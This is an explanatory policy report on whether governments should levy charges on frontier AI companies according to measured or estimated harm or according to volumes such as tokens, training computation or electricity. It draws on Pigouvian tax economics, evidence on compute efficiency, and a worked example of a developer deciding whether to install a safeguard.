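# Charges on frontier AI training and use: whether to levy them on harm or on volume

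## What a charge on AI training or use is, and what it can be levied on

A charge on AI is a payment that a government collects from the companies that train or run AI systems, or from their customers, in proportion to something the government can count or estimate. Proposals for such a charge multiplied in 2025 and 2026, and they differ in what they would count. Some would count the computation used to build a model, and others the text the model produces, the electricity it uses, the revenue it brings in, or the damage it does to people who neither sold nor bought it. A charge on damage and a charge on computation can raise the same sum from a company but lead it to behave quite differently.

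The economic case for charging starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Arthur Pigou, the English economist who set out the argument in 1920, used factory smoke as an example. The price of the factory's goods covers coal and labour but not the harm that soot does to the neighbours, so the factory makes more soot than it would if the buyer or seller had to pay for that harm. A corrective charge, also called a Pigouvian tax, makes them pay for it. Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the rate should ideally equal the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, but that governments often struggle to estimate this harm.

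### Taxing fuel and taxing exhaust

The base of a charge is the quantity on which a government calculates it. For cars, a fuel tax has gallons as its base, and an exhaust charge has grams of pollutant. The exhaust harms other people, but fuel is easier for the government to count.

Suppose two cars each burn 10 gallons of fuel a week. The new one emits 4 grams of pollutant per gallon and the old one 40, and each gram does one cent of damage to other people. An exhaust charge of one cent per gram would cost the new car's owner 40 cents a week and the old car's owner $4. A fuel tax would have to be 22 cents a gallon to raise the same total, and each owner would pay $2.20. Now suppose the old car's owner could halve its emissions by repairing its pollution controls, at a cost of $1 a week. The repair would save $2 a week under the exhaust charge but nothing under the fuel tax, so the owner would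 make it only under the exhaust charge.

Let *q* be the amount of activity (gallons, in this case) and *h* the harm per unit of activity. A charge on harm is *t × h × q*, where *t* is the rate per unit of harm. A charge on volume is *s × q*, where *s* is the rate per unit of activity. Lowering *q* reduces both charges, but lowering *h*, which is called abatement, reduces only the charge on harm.

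*Can Taxes on Cars and on Gasoline Mimic an Unavailable Tax*, a 1999 paper by the economists Fullerton and West, lists four ways in which drivers could cut pollution: drive less, buy a smaller car, use cleaner fuel, or repair the pollution controls. A tax on exhaust would encourage whichever of these is cheapest. A fuel tax also encourages people to drive less and buy smaller cars, but not to use cleaner fuel or make repairs, because those don't change how many gallons they buy. No technology at the time could measure each car's total emissions, so Fullerton and West looked for substitutes for an exhaust tax. They showed that in a simple model where all consumers are alike, a fuel tax, a tax on engine size and a subsidy for pollution controls could together do as well as an exhaust tax.

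To account for differences among real drivers, Fullerton and West matched 1,261 people and their cars to Californian emissions data in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution* (2010). A fuel tax alone achieved 62 percent of the welfare gain from an ideal exhaust tax, and the best combination of taxes on fuel, engine size and the car's age achieved 71 percent. But in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), Knittel and Sandler found that the best available fuel tax removed less than a third of the loss from pollution. Their data covered Californian vehicles from 1998 to 2008, according to NBER's *Gasoline Taxation and Air Pollution*.

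The two estimates rest on different data and models, so the gap between them may not have a single cause. Knittel and Sandler say the fuel tax performs poorly in their case because cars differ in how much harm they do per gallon and drivers differ in how they respond to a higher price. If every gallon did the same harm and nobody could change that, a fuel tax would work as well as an exhaust charge. For AI, the choice between charging for harm and charging for volume therefore depends largely on how much harm varies between units of activity and how far developers can reduce the harm per unit.

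The payer matters as well as the base. The law may name one party as the taxpayer and have another hand over the money, as when a shop collects sales tax from its customers. A third party may bear the cost, because companies raise their prices. Faivre and Cen point out that passing on a corrective charge need not be the flaw people often consider it, since a higher price also makes customers buy less of the harmful thing.

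### What the two bases mean for AI

In training, a developer builds a model by running a large body of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Deployment is the use of the finished model, by customers or inside the company that made it. Both take computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers.

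A token is a piece of text or other data that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of a word. Providers typically bill for both input and output tokens, so they already count them, as National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* observes. Training data is also measured in tokens. Faivre and Cen put it at about 240 billion unique tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 15 trillion for Meta's later Llama 3. But proposals for a "token tax" usually concern the tokens processed when a model is used, not when it is trained.

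Environmental economists would call tokens sold, and the revenue from them, output. Training computation and electricity are strictly inputs, as fuel is to driving. People still loosely call a charge on training computation an output charge. This matters little for most purposes, because a charge on computation, like one on fuel or tokens, is the same for each unit however much harm that unit does.

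The difference does matter in one way, because a company can often make the same product with less input. The tax economists Gordon and Patel note in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the base of a tax on training computation shrinks as training grows more efficient. A developer might then build an equally capable, and equally dangerous, model and pay less tax.

"Emissions" is the harder word to carry over, because for AI it can mean three things:

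- **Literal carbon.** A regulator can take the electricity that a data centre uses, multiply it by the carbon released in generating that electricity, and arrive at a serviceable figure.
- **Recorded incidents.** The developer pays after something has gone wrong, for instance when investigators trace a cyberattack to its model. This requires someone to notice the incident and to settle how much of it was the model's doing.
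- **Estimated risk.** The developer pays before anything has gone wrong, according to tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. For catastrophic risks, Faivre and Cen call the capability, the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative".

A charge on estimated risk is harder to describe than a charge on exhaust, because pollution comes out of a pipe and risk has no comparable physical outlet. But the choice between charging for risk and charging for volume could matter a great deal. Suppose two developers each sell a billion tokens of equally capable models, and only the first has installed filters that stop people from using the model to write attack software. Both would owe the same under a token tax, but the first would owe less under a charge on estimated risk, provided that the regulator could tell whether the filters work.

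### Three reasons to charge

Governments want charges on AI for different reasons, and a base that suits one reason may not suit another. Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes, which are to correct behaviour, to pay for oversight, and to redistribute AI's gains and costs. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a US research group, also lists distribution and specific harms, but its third category is acquiring a public stake in AI companies. Faivre and Cen's division is more useful for choosing a base, with general revenue-raising placed beside redistribution.

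A charge meant to correct harm has the strictest requirements for its base. The base must track the harm closely, and the payer must still be able to reduce that base, or the charge won't change behavior at the margin. A token tax meant to prevent cyberattacks fails the first requirement to the extent that it taxes harmless and dangerous tokens at the same rate.

A charge that pays for oversight has much looser requirements. Its base only has to identify the companies that make work for the regulator. Faivre and Cen suggest the computation used to train the most advanced models, or deployment in high-risk settings. The amount raised can also be small. They report that for the 2026 fiscal year Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the US standards agency NIST, of which up to $10 million could go to its centre for AI standards. A charge of that size, spread across the industry,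 would hardly change any company's plans, whatever its base.

A charge meant for revenue or redistribution should be levied on something that tracks the money made from AI. Ben Ansell, an Oxford professor writing for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, proposed an international token tax "to directly trap a portion of the value created by AI models", according to The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026). The relevant objections to such a tax are that tokens may be a poor measure of value or that companies may find ways to avoid the count, not that tokens are a poor measure of harm.

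These purposes can also conflict. Gordon and Patel argue that a tax which sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises serious money probably does little to slow AI down. A moderate rate can reduce use somewhat and still raise some money. But if a charge on harm led every developer to remove the harm, it would succeed completely as a correction and raise nothing, even if a finance ministry had come to rely on the revenue.

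In US law, whether a charge is a tax or a fee depends mainly on its purpose. In nearly every state, taxes raise money for general public spending and fees cover the cost of a service, according to Tax Foundation's *How Is the Money Used?*. A regulatory fee falls on the companies that an agency regulates, and it supports only that agency's programme, according to Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections*. A fee therefore suits funding oversight but not correcting for harm, because the cost of running an agency bears no particular relation to the harm it oversees. A corrective charge on AI would more naturally be a tax. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) describes Congress's power to tax as broad, although in a few cases in the 1920s and 1930s the Supreme Court struck down taxes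 that worked as regulatory penalties.

### The proposals of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 there were enough proposals to need a catalogue. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, compiled one for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a US university policy group. In the same month Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur published a survey of their own, Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). Ramzanali's catalogue sorts the options by what they fall on and who would pay:

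| Group | Options | Who would pay | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Taxes on electricity, property, gross receipts or emissions |
| Chips | 2 | Data-centre operators, importers, exporters | Equipment tax; tariff or export fee |
| Data | 3 | Model makers, platforms, data brokers | Data tax |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and business users | Taxes on revenue, tokens or windfall profits |
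| Automation | 4 | Employers | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| General reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals, heirs | Value-added tax, higher capital gains tax |

Only one of the 34 options, the data-centre emissions tax, is levied on an emission, and none is levied on risk. The layoff tax and the surcharge for displaced workers come fairly close to a charge on harm, since losing a job is a harm in itself, but employers would pay them, not the model's developer. Most of the other options fall on some quantity of activity, on property or on profits. Although most of the proposed bases measure volume, Ramzanali's stated aims go beyond revenue. They include the corrective aims of making data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours and discouraging layoffs and speculative investment.

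The bills before the US Congress look much the same. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy's round-up from August 2026, describes proposed charges on data centres' receipts, on their electricity and on tokens. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in the country, according to Faivre and Cen.

One of the bills in Leddy's round-up does respond to observed harm, because it would link the rate of its token tax to the unemployment rate. There is an argument for a variable rate, since even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether AI will replace workers or complement them. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, also extend a macroeconomic model of automation to show that any fixed policy is too fragile. Tying the rate to unemployment is a sensible way to deal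 with uncertainty about the whole economy, but it does not work like an exhaust charge. A single company barely affects national unemployment, so one that tries hard to keep its staff faces the same rate as one that does not.

Even volume is hard to count. "What counts as one robot?" asked Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a US policy group, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), and he had the same doubt about tokens. The preference for volume is still understandable, because many lawmakers want money to help displaced workers or the communities around data centres, and a rough measure of activity may be enough for that. Unlike risk, volume is also already measured for billing, since utilities meter the electricity that data centres use and AI providers count tokens to invoice customers.

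## Naming the harm and finding where it arises

Before a government chooses the base for a charge, it has to name the harm and work out who causes it and at what point, because a token count may be a fair guide to one harm and useless for another. Some harms grow as developers train models, and others grow as people use them. A few depend on a single decision, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, which no measure of volume captures.

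Faivre and Cen list eight harms that AI may impose on outsiders: strain on electricity and water supplies, job displacement, wider environmental damage, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and catastrophe. They doubt that governments should tax all eight. A charge on discrimination or lost privacy would suggest that a company may violate people's rights as long as it pays.

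They favour a charge downstream, near the customer, if harm grows with use and customers can switch to something less harmful. They favour a charge upstream, near production, if harm is hard to reverse. A charge on use works for electricity because using less next month does less harm next month. But no later payment can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

"Upstream" can mean either training or release, though. Faivre and Cen's example of irreversible harm is the unrestricted availability of frontier models (the most capable of their time) without safeguards. That harm comes from release, but under a charge on training computation, a developer that trained a powerful model and kept it private would pay the same as a rival that put an equally large model online.

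### Power and carbon

A data centre draws electricity whether its chips are training a model or answering a customer, and the effect on its neighbours is the same. Electricity is therefore a better base than tokens for a charge on this harm. Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax would miss much of the training.

The harm per kilowatt-hour still varies. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, but using a gallon of cooling water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one. Where a carbon tax already exists, a second charge on the same emissions would make data centres pay twice.

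Some of the strain comes from electrical capacity that is built but not used. Utilities build for the demand that data centres predict, and if that demand doesn't arrive, regulators may let the utilities recover the cost from other customers. Ohio's utility regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. If a data centre reserved 100 megawatts and used 40, a tax on electricity use would apply only to the 40, while Ohio's rule would charge it for 85. Reserved capacity is therefore a better base than electricity use for charging for this part of the harm.

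### Job displacement

Faivre and Cen do not treat the replacement of a worker as an externality in itself. The external costs are the wider effects: skills lose value in many occupations at once, displaced workers spend less, and the government collects less payroll tax just as more people need support. A model displaces workers only when it is used, so a charge on use is much better justified here than a charge on training. The employer decides to replace a worker, using a model that the developer supplies.

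Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that tokens are a better measure of displaced work than FLOP. They imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and whose developer then halves the computation needed to produce those tokens. The model displaces as much work as before, and a token tax would stay the same, but a tax on FLOP would fall by half.

This works as long as the number of tokens per task stays the same, which it may not. A model that reasons at length before answering can use many more tokens to build the same website. Tokens also don't show whether anyone lost a job. Suppose two accounting firms each buy 50 million tokens a month. One keeps all its staff and takes on more clients, and the other dismisses a third of its accountants. Both would owe the same token tax.

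Neither firm would owe anything under the design that Irwin and colleagues prefer, which taxes only final consumption and exempts AI that one business buys from another, so as not to discourage investment. This is a reasonable way to raise revenue, but it is poorly suited to correcting for displacement, because it exempts the purchases most likely to displace people.

### Cyber misuse

The attacker causes this harm most directly, and the developer contributes by making attacks cheaper or easier. Victims bear the costs, along with everyone who then pays more for insurance and security.

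The harm happens during use but depends little on the amount of use. An attacker might need a few thousand tokens to find a flaw in a hospital's software, while a school might use millions to plan lessons. The harm depends far more on what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold.

Recent surveys give some reason to doubt that harm rises in step with use. *Data Insights*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that polls of US adults in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss many attacks on companies and governments.

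### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risks include the loss of human control over AI systems and the use of AI to make biological weapons. The danger could arise inside an AI company during training or testing, when the company releases a model, or when someone later misuses the model.

For the risks of large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxes on excess or windfall profits, which would fall on the companies that gain most from building the models. They concede that such taxes do not put a price on any particular harm. The taxes would also raise nothing from a company that takes large risks while losing money. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic was projecting a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to reporting collected by Epoch AI.

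The most common alternative is training computation, which some governments have already used to decide which models to watch.

### Does training computation track risk?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds but calls computation a "very crude proxy" for risk.

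Their argument has three steps. More computation reduces a model's loss, a measure of the errors in its predictions. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability tends to come with greater risk. None of these relationships is exact, and the uncertainty compounds from one step to the next. If each relationship had a correlation of 0.8, and each step depended only on the one before, the correlation between computation and risk would be only about 0.5.

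Heim and Koessler still preferred computation to the alternatives as an initial filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) considered risk the ideal measure in theory but found estimates of it too unreliable. They recommended relying mainly on capability tests instead, and also using computation to pick out the models worth testing.

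But a charge requires a closer link between computation and harm than a filter does. A filter only has to place most of the risky models above a threshold. A charge per FLOP treats a training run that uses ten times as much computation as ten times as harmful, which neither of these papers claimed. And evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the link between computation and capability has weakened.

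Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computation for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved two- to sixfold. At those rates, the largest run would be 10 to 30 times as effective after a year, but with a fixed charge per FLOP, the total charge on it would rise only fivefold.

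Several newer estimates of efficiency gains are higher. Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of about tenfold, but from a handful of cases that range from 2 to 400. For developers catching up with an existing capability, the figure may be 16 to 60, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the US research institute MIRI.

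Suppose Ho's best guess is right, and a government charges $100 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A year later, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP and pay $10 million. After another year the charge would be $1 million, though the model could be just as dangerous.

The government could raise the rate every year to compensate, but it would not know by how much. The right adjustment may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. If the pattern holds, a single yearly correction would be too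 large for small runs or too small for large ones.

A developer can also use **distillation**, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took only 3 percent of the computation. A charge on the new model's training run would leave out the much larger run that made it possible.

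**Reinforcement learning.** In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training computation, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more.

That advice soon became outdated. Pre-training drove much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but developers have since shifted towards reinforcement learning, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that the resulting reasoning models were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer had been.

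OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives an illustration in which newer methods allow $2 million of post-training on top of $20 million of pre-training to match what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training. A charge on training computation would have fallen as capability rose. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the new methods, so the case does not show that computation has stopped mattering.

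**Computation at the time of use.** A finished model can often do better if it spends more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with pre-training:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference*

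An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and inference is running a finished model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and users then spend 10,000 times the usual computation on each answer. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. But the developer would pay about 600 times less than if it had reached that level through pre-training alone. Ord adds that many of the methods stop helping beyond a certain point and work best on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Some cyberattacks could well be problems of this kind, since an attacker can see whether a break-in worked.

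*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, US and UK rules based on training computation all leave out inference. It also describes other ways capability can grow after training. Someone can connect a modest model to tools and a memory so that it works as an agent, or compress an advanced capability into a model small enough to run on a home computer.

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would leave out how many people use the model and for what. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this gap among the weaknesses of computation thresholds. Researchers have not reached a consensus on those thresholds, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). Some would keep them, some would drop them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

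Training computation is a sensible way to decide which developers deserve attention, because the largest runs tend to produce some of the most capable models, but it is a poor way to decide how much each developer should pay for risk.

### The first developer and those who follow

A company that emits twice as much carbon does roughly twice as much damage, but dangerous AI capabilities may not add up this way. Suppose a developer publishes the first model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and five other developers then publish models that can do the same. The later models give the novice little that he didn't already have. A uniform charge per FLOP or per token would make those five developers pay for a danger they barely increased.

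This objection is strong where the harm is that a new ability becomes available, but much weaker for accidents. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of a system. The chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. The tenth developer adds about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the first. The objection hardly applies to electricity or jobs, since a follower's data centre uses as much power per chip as anyone else's.

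Followers can also be more dangerous than the leader. A developer can block requests and close accounts when a model runs on its own servers, but not when others run the model from published weights, the numbers that make it work. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. In its review of 2025, Epoch concluded that new capabilities would probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". If the leader has good safeguards, the first open-weight model with similar capabilities may add more risk than the leader's model did.

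The short gap also affects how much blame the leader deserves. If a rival would have reached the same capability four months later anyway, the leader has only brought the danger forward by four months. But the leader also makes it easier for others to catch up. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that competitors can skip expensive experiments once they know what works. They also cite Anthropic's statement that the Chinese company MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

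A charge on training computation would fall more heavily on the leader, because followers need less computation to catch up. With efficiency improving tenfold a year, a developer that matched the leader a year later would pay a tenth as much. But this discount would not depend on how much risk the follower adds, so a careful company would get the same discount as one that published its weights without safeguards.

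For risks that come from new capabilities, a charge per model makes more sense than a charge per unit. The charge could be higher for a model that can do something dangerous that no available model can, and there could be a separate charge for releasing weights. Both would require capability tests, and the result would be closer to a charge on harm than on volume.

### Charging training or charging use

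Charges on use in particular face another objection. Most people use AI for ordinary tasks, such as writing emails or fixing code. A token tax makes those tasks more expensive but does not directly charge the training run that creates a dangerous capability.

A flat charge per token could push customers towards more powerful models. Suppose a small model costs 50 cents per million tokens and a large one costs $20, and the government adds a charge of $1 per million tokens to both. The price of the small model triples, while the price of the large one rises by 5 percent. A customer who was undecided between them now has more reason to choose the large one.

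A charge on use would also leave a large part of the business untaxed. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computation for developing models and $2.7 billion on running them for customers, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. The charge would have covered only about 40 percent of that spending. A tax at the point of sale also misses the tokens that developers use themselves. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

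The objection assumes, however, that the harm comes from training. If a government is worried about jobs, the harm arises from ordinary tasks. Computation during use can also add to dangerous capabilities, so a charge on training alone would miss part of the catastrophic risk.

A token tax may also discourage some training indirectly. Developers train models to sell their use, so if they expect to sell less, they have less reason to pay for a large training run. This effect is probably weak for a company whose investors already accept losses in the hope of much larger profits later. It also does not favour safer models over more dangerous ones.

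A charge on training can miss even more than a charge on use if the law counts only the final run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on computation in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, the figures were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If Anthropic's share was in the same range, its final runs cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion in 2025, or about 6 to 14 percent of its total spending on computation. The shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending.

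The boundary between training and use is also becoming less clear. During reinforcement learning, a model produces large amounts of text as it attempts tasks, much as it would for a customer. A law that counted every token a model generated, including inside the company, would cover much of this work. A charge on all AI computation would cover the rest, but it would also reach far beyond the companies that build the most dangerous models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025.

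### The harms and the nearest volumes

| Harm | Where it arises | Can a regulator measure it? | Closest volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | Training and use | Fairly well, from metered electricity and how it was generated | Electricity, adjusted for its source |
| Strain on local power and water | Training and use, and capacity reserved but not used | Partly; the harm per unit varies by place | Electricity, water or reserved capacity |
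| Job displacement | Use by employers | Poorly; replacement is hard to tell from assistance | Tokens or spending on AI services, including by businesses |
| Misinformation | Use | Poorly; the harm is spread thinly and hard to trace | Tokens, loosely |
| Cyber misuse | Release and use | Some incidents afterwards; beforehand only by estimate | None is close |
| Catastrophic risk | Training, release and use | Only by estimate | Training computation, as a filter |
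| Privacy loss and discrimination | Collection of data, and decisions made with AI | Poorly; the harm is hard to value | None; a charge may be the wrong remedy |

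## How a charge on harm and a charge on volume change what developers do

A company that pays for the harm it does can lower its bill by doing less harm with each unit it sells or by selling fewer units. Economists call the fall in harm from cleaner or safer production the **substitution effect**, because the company substitutes something else, such as labour or equipment, for the harmful part of its process. They call the fall in harm from producing less the **output effect**. This happens mostly because the charge and the cost of safer production raise the product's price, so customers buy less of it.

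A charge on volume encourages developers only to produce fewer tokens, because making each token safer leaves the number of tokens, and so the bill, about the same.

A charge set as a percentage of the price can work against safety. Irwin and colleagues would calculate their token tax as a percentage of what the provider bills. At their illustrative rate of 10 percent, a developer whose safety work added $0.30 to the price of a unit would owe another $0.03 in tax on that unit.

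The effect of a charge on developers depends on how the government calculates it, whatever the charge is called. *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 1999) mentions European taxes on industrial effluent that assumed one rate of pollution per unit of output for a whole industry. A factory that cleaned up its wastewater owed as much as before. An AI "risk charge" that assumed the same risk per token for every large model would likewise be a charge on volume.

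Companies respond to the exact quantity the tax authority counts. Faivre and Cen compare two possible tax credits for developers that pay writers and artists for training data. A credit based on the total paid would encourage a few large licensing deals, while a credit based on the number of people paid would encourage many small payments.

### A model of the two charges

Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf wanted to know how much a government loses by taxing a polluting industry's output instead of its pollution. Their model has many identical households and two goods. Producers make the clean good with labour alone and the dirty good with labour and emissions, and can substitute one for the other. The government already taxes wages at 40 percent to pay for a fixed amount of public services, and uses the money from any pollution charge to lower the wage tax.

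The model also assumes complete information and perfect competition, in which no company can influence prices. It leaves out the cost of measuring emissions, which can change which tax is best. *The choice between emission taxes and output taxes under imperfect monitoring* (Schmutzler and Goulder, 1997) found that a pure emissions tax is usually not the best choice when monitoring is costly.

Calculating the best rates starts with marginal damage, the harm that one more unit of emissions does to other people. In the model, a unit is the amount that costs a company $1 to cart away, and Fullerton and colleagues assume that it does $0.30 of damage. If there were no other taxes, the best charge on harm would be $0.30 per unit.

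But a pollution charge raises prices, so wages buy less and people have less reason to work. The wage tax already discourages work, and the pollution charge makes this worse. To allow for it, the model divides the damage by the **marginal cost of public funds**, which is what society gives up when the government raises one more dollar through the wage tax, including the value of the lost work:

*cost of funds = 1 ÷ (1 − e × w ÷ (1 − w))*

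Here *w* is the wage tax rate, 0.4, and *e* is how strongly work responds to pay. Fullerton and colleagues set *e* at 0.3, which means people work 0.3 percent more if their pay rises 1 percent. Then *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.2, and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) is 1.25. So each extra dollar of revenue costs society $1.25.

The two rates follow:

*harm rate = marginal damage ÷ cost of funds = 0.30 ÷ 1.25 = 0.24*

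*volume rate = harm rate × average emissions per unit of output = 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12*

The 0.5 comes from the assumption that emissions equal half of output. A government that can't tax emissions should therefore tax the dirty good at 12 percent.

In *Pigou meets Mirrlees*, Jacobs and de Mooij (2015) dispute the division by the cost of public funds. In their example, it cuts a carbon tax from $33 a tonne to $25, but they argue that this cut results from assuming identical households. If people were identical, the government could collect the same lump sum from each of them, which would not discourage work, and it would not need a wage tax. Real governments tax wages because some people earn more than others, and the redistribution is a benefit. Jacobs and de Mooij show that in the best possible tax system this benefit exactly offsets the cost of the lost work, so the cost of public funds is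 1.

The rates in the model would then be 0.30 and 0.15. If a government redistributes too much or too little, the cost of funds can be above or below 1. The dispute affects how high a charge should be but has little effect on what its base should be, because a change in the cost of funds moves both rates in the same proportion.

### Why the charge on harm does better

In the model, when neither the dirty good nor its emissions are already taxed, a small volume tax raises welfare less than half as much as a small emissions tax. More than half of the gain from the emissions tax comes from changes in how producers make the good.

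The reason is easier to see in a simplified version without the wage tax. Suppose that either charge raises the price of the dirty good by 1 percent. With the elasticities that Fullerton and colleagues chose, customers buy slightly less, and emissions fall by less than 1 percent. A charge on volume has no further effect on emissions, but a charge on harm also makes emissions more expensive relative to labour, so producers use more labour and emit less for each unit. According to the same formulas, this cuts emissions by another 1 percent.

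The "less than half" figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any real industry. Fullerton and colleagues say there is little evidence on how easily producers can replace emissions with other inputs, or consumers one good with another. They tried other values and found that producers' flexibility matters far more than consumers'. The easier it is to clean up production, the more a government loses by charging for volume instead of harm, and it would lose nothing if producers couldn't clean up at all.

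### Why a blunt charge should not be a low one

In this model, a volume tax should raise the price of the dirty good by as much as the ideal emissions tax would have, even though it is poorly aimed. If the emissions tax would have raised the price by 12 percent, the volume tax should too. Each additional unit does a certain amount of harm, and customers who don't pay for that harm buy too much, whether or not producers could have made the unit more cleanly. The government therefore still wants the output effect, even if it can't have the substitution effect.

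The volume tax should raise the price slightly more than the emissions tax would, because it leaves the emissions from each unit unchanged. Producers who are taxed on emissions reduce them, so customers pay for less harm in the price of each unit.

A discount makes sense if the government already taxes the harm another way. With an emissions tax of 0.24 in place, the best volume tax is zero. If the emissions tax were limited to 0.10 for political reasons, a volume tax of (0.24 − 0.10) × 0.5, or 0.07, would provide the rest of the output effect.

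### An AI developer with a safeguard to install

In an invented case with simpler numbers, a developer sells 100 units of use, where a unit might be a million tokens, and each unit causes $1 of harm to outsiders. A safeguard that costs $0.30 a unit would cut the harm to $0.40 a unit. Competition is perfect, so the developer sells at cost and passes any extra cost on to customers in full. Sales fall by 20 units for every $1 added to the price. The government can measure harm for free, and there are no other taxes.

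Under a charge of $1 per dollar of harm, the developer would owe $1 a unit without the safeguard. Installing it costs $0.30 a unit and cuts the charge to $0.40, for a total of $0.70, so the developer installs it. The price rises by $0.70 and sales fall by 20 × 0.70 = 14 units, to 86. The remaining harm is 86 × $0.40 = $34.40.

**With a charge of $1 per unit**, the developer owes the same amount whether or not it installs the safeguard. It doesn't install it, because doing so would add $0.30 to the cost without reducing the charge. The price rises by $1, sales fall to 80 units and the remaining harm is $80.

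The net gain is the fall in harm minus the cost of achieving it. That cost includes the safeguard and the loss to customers who give up something they wanted. A customer who stops buying when the price rises by $0.70 must have valued the unit at between $0 and $0.70 more than the old price. Because sales fall steadily as the price rises, the average loss per unit is half of $0.70, so the loss on 14 units is 14 × $0.35 = $4.90. Under the charge on volume, the loss is 20 × $0.50 = $10. The charge itself is neither a gain nor a loss here, since it only moves money from customers to the government.

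| | Charge on harm | Charge on volume |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 86 | 80 |
| Remaining harm | $34.40 | $80.00 |
| Fall in harm, from $100 | $65.60 | $20.00 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $25.80 | $0 |
| Value lost by customers | $4.90 | $10.00 |
| **Net gain** | **$34.90** | **$10.00** |
| Government revenue | $34.40 | $80.00 |

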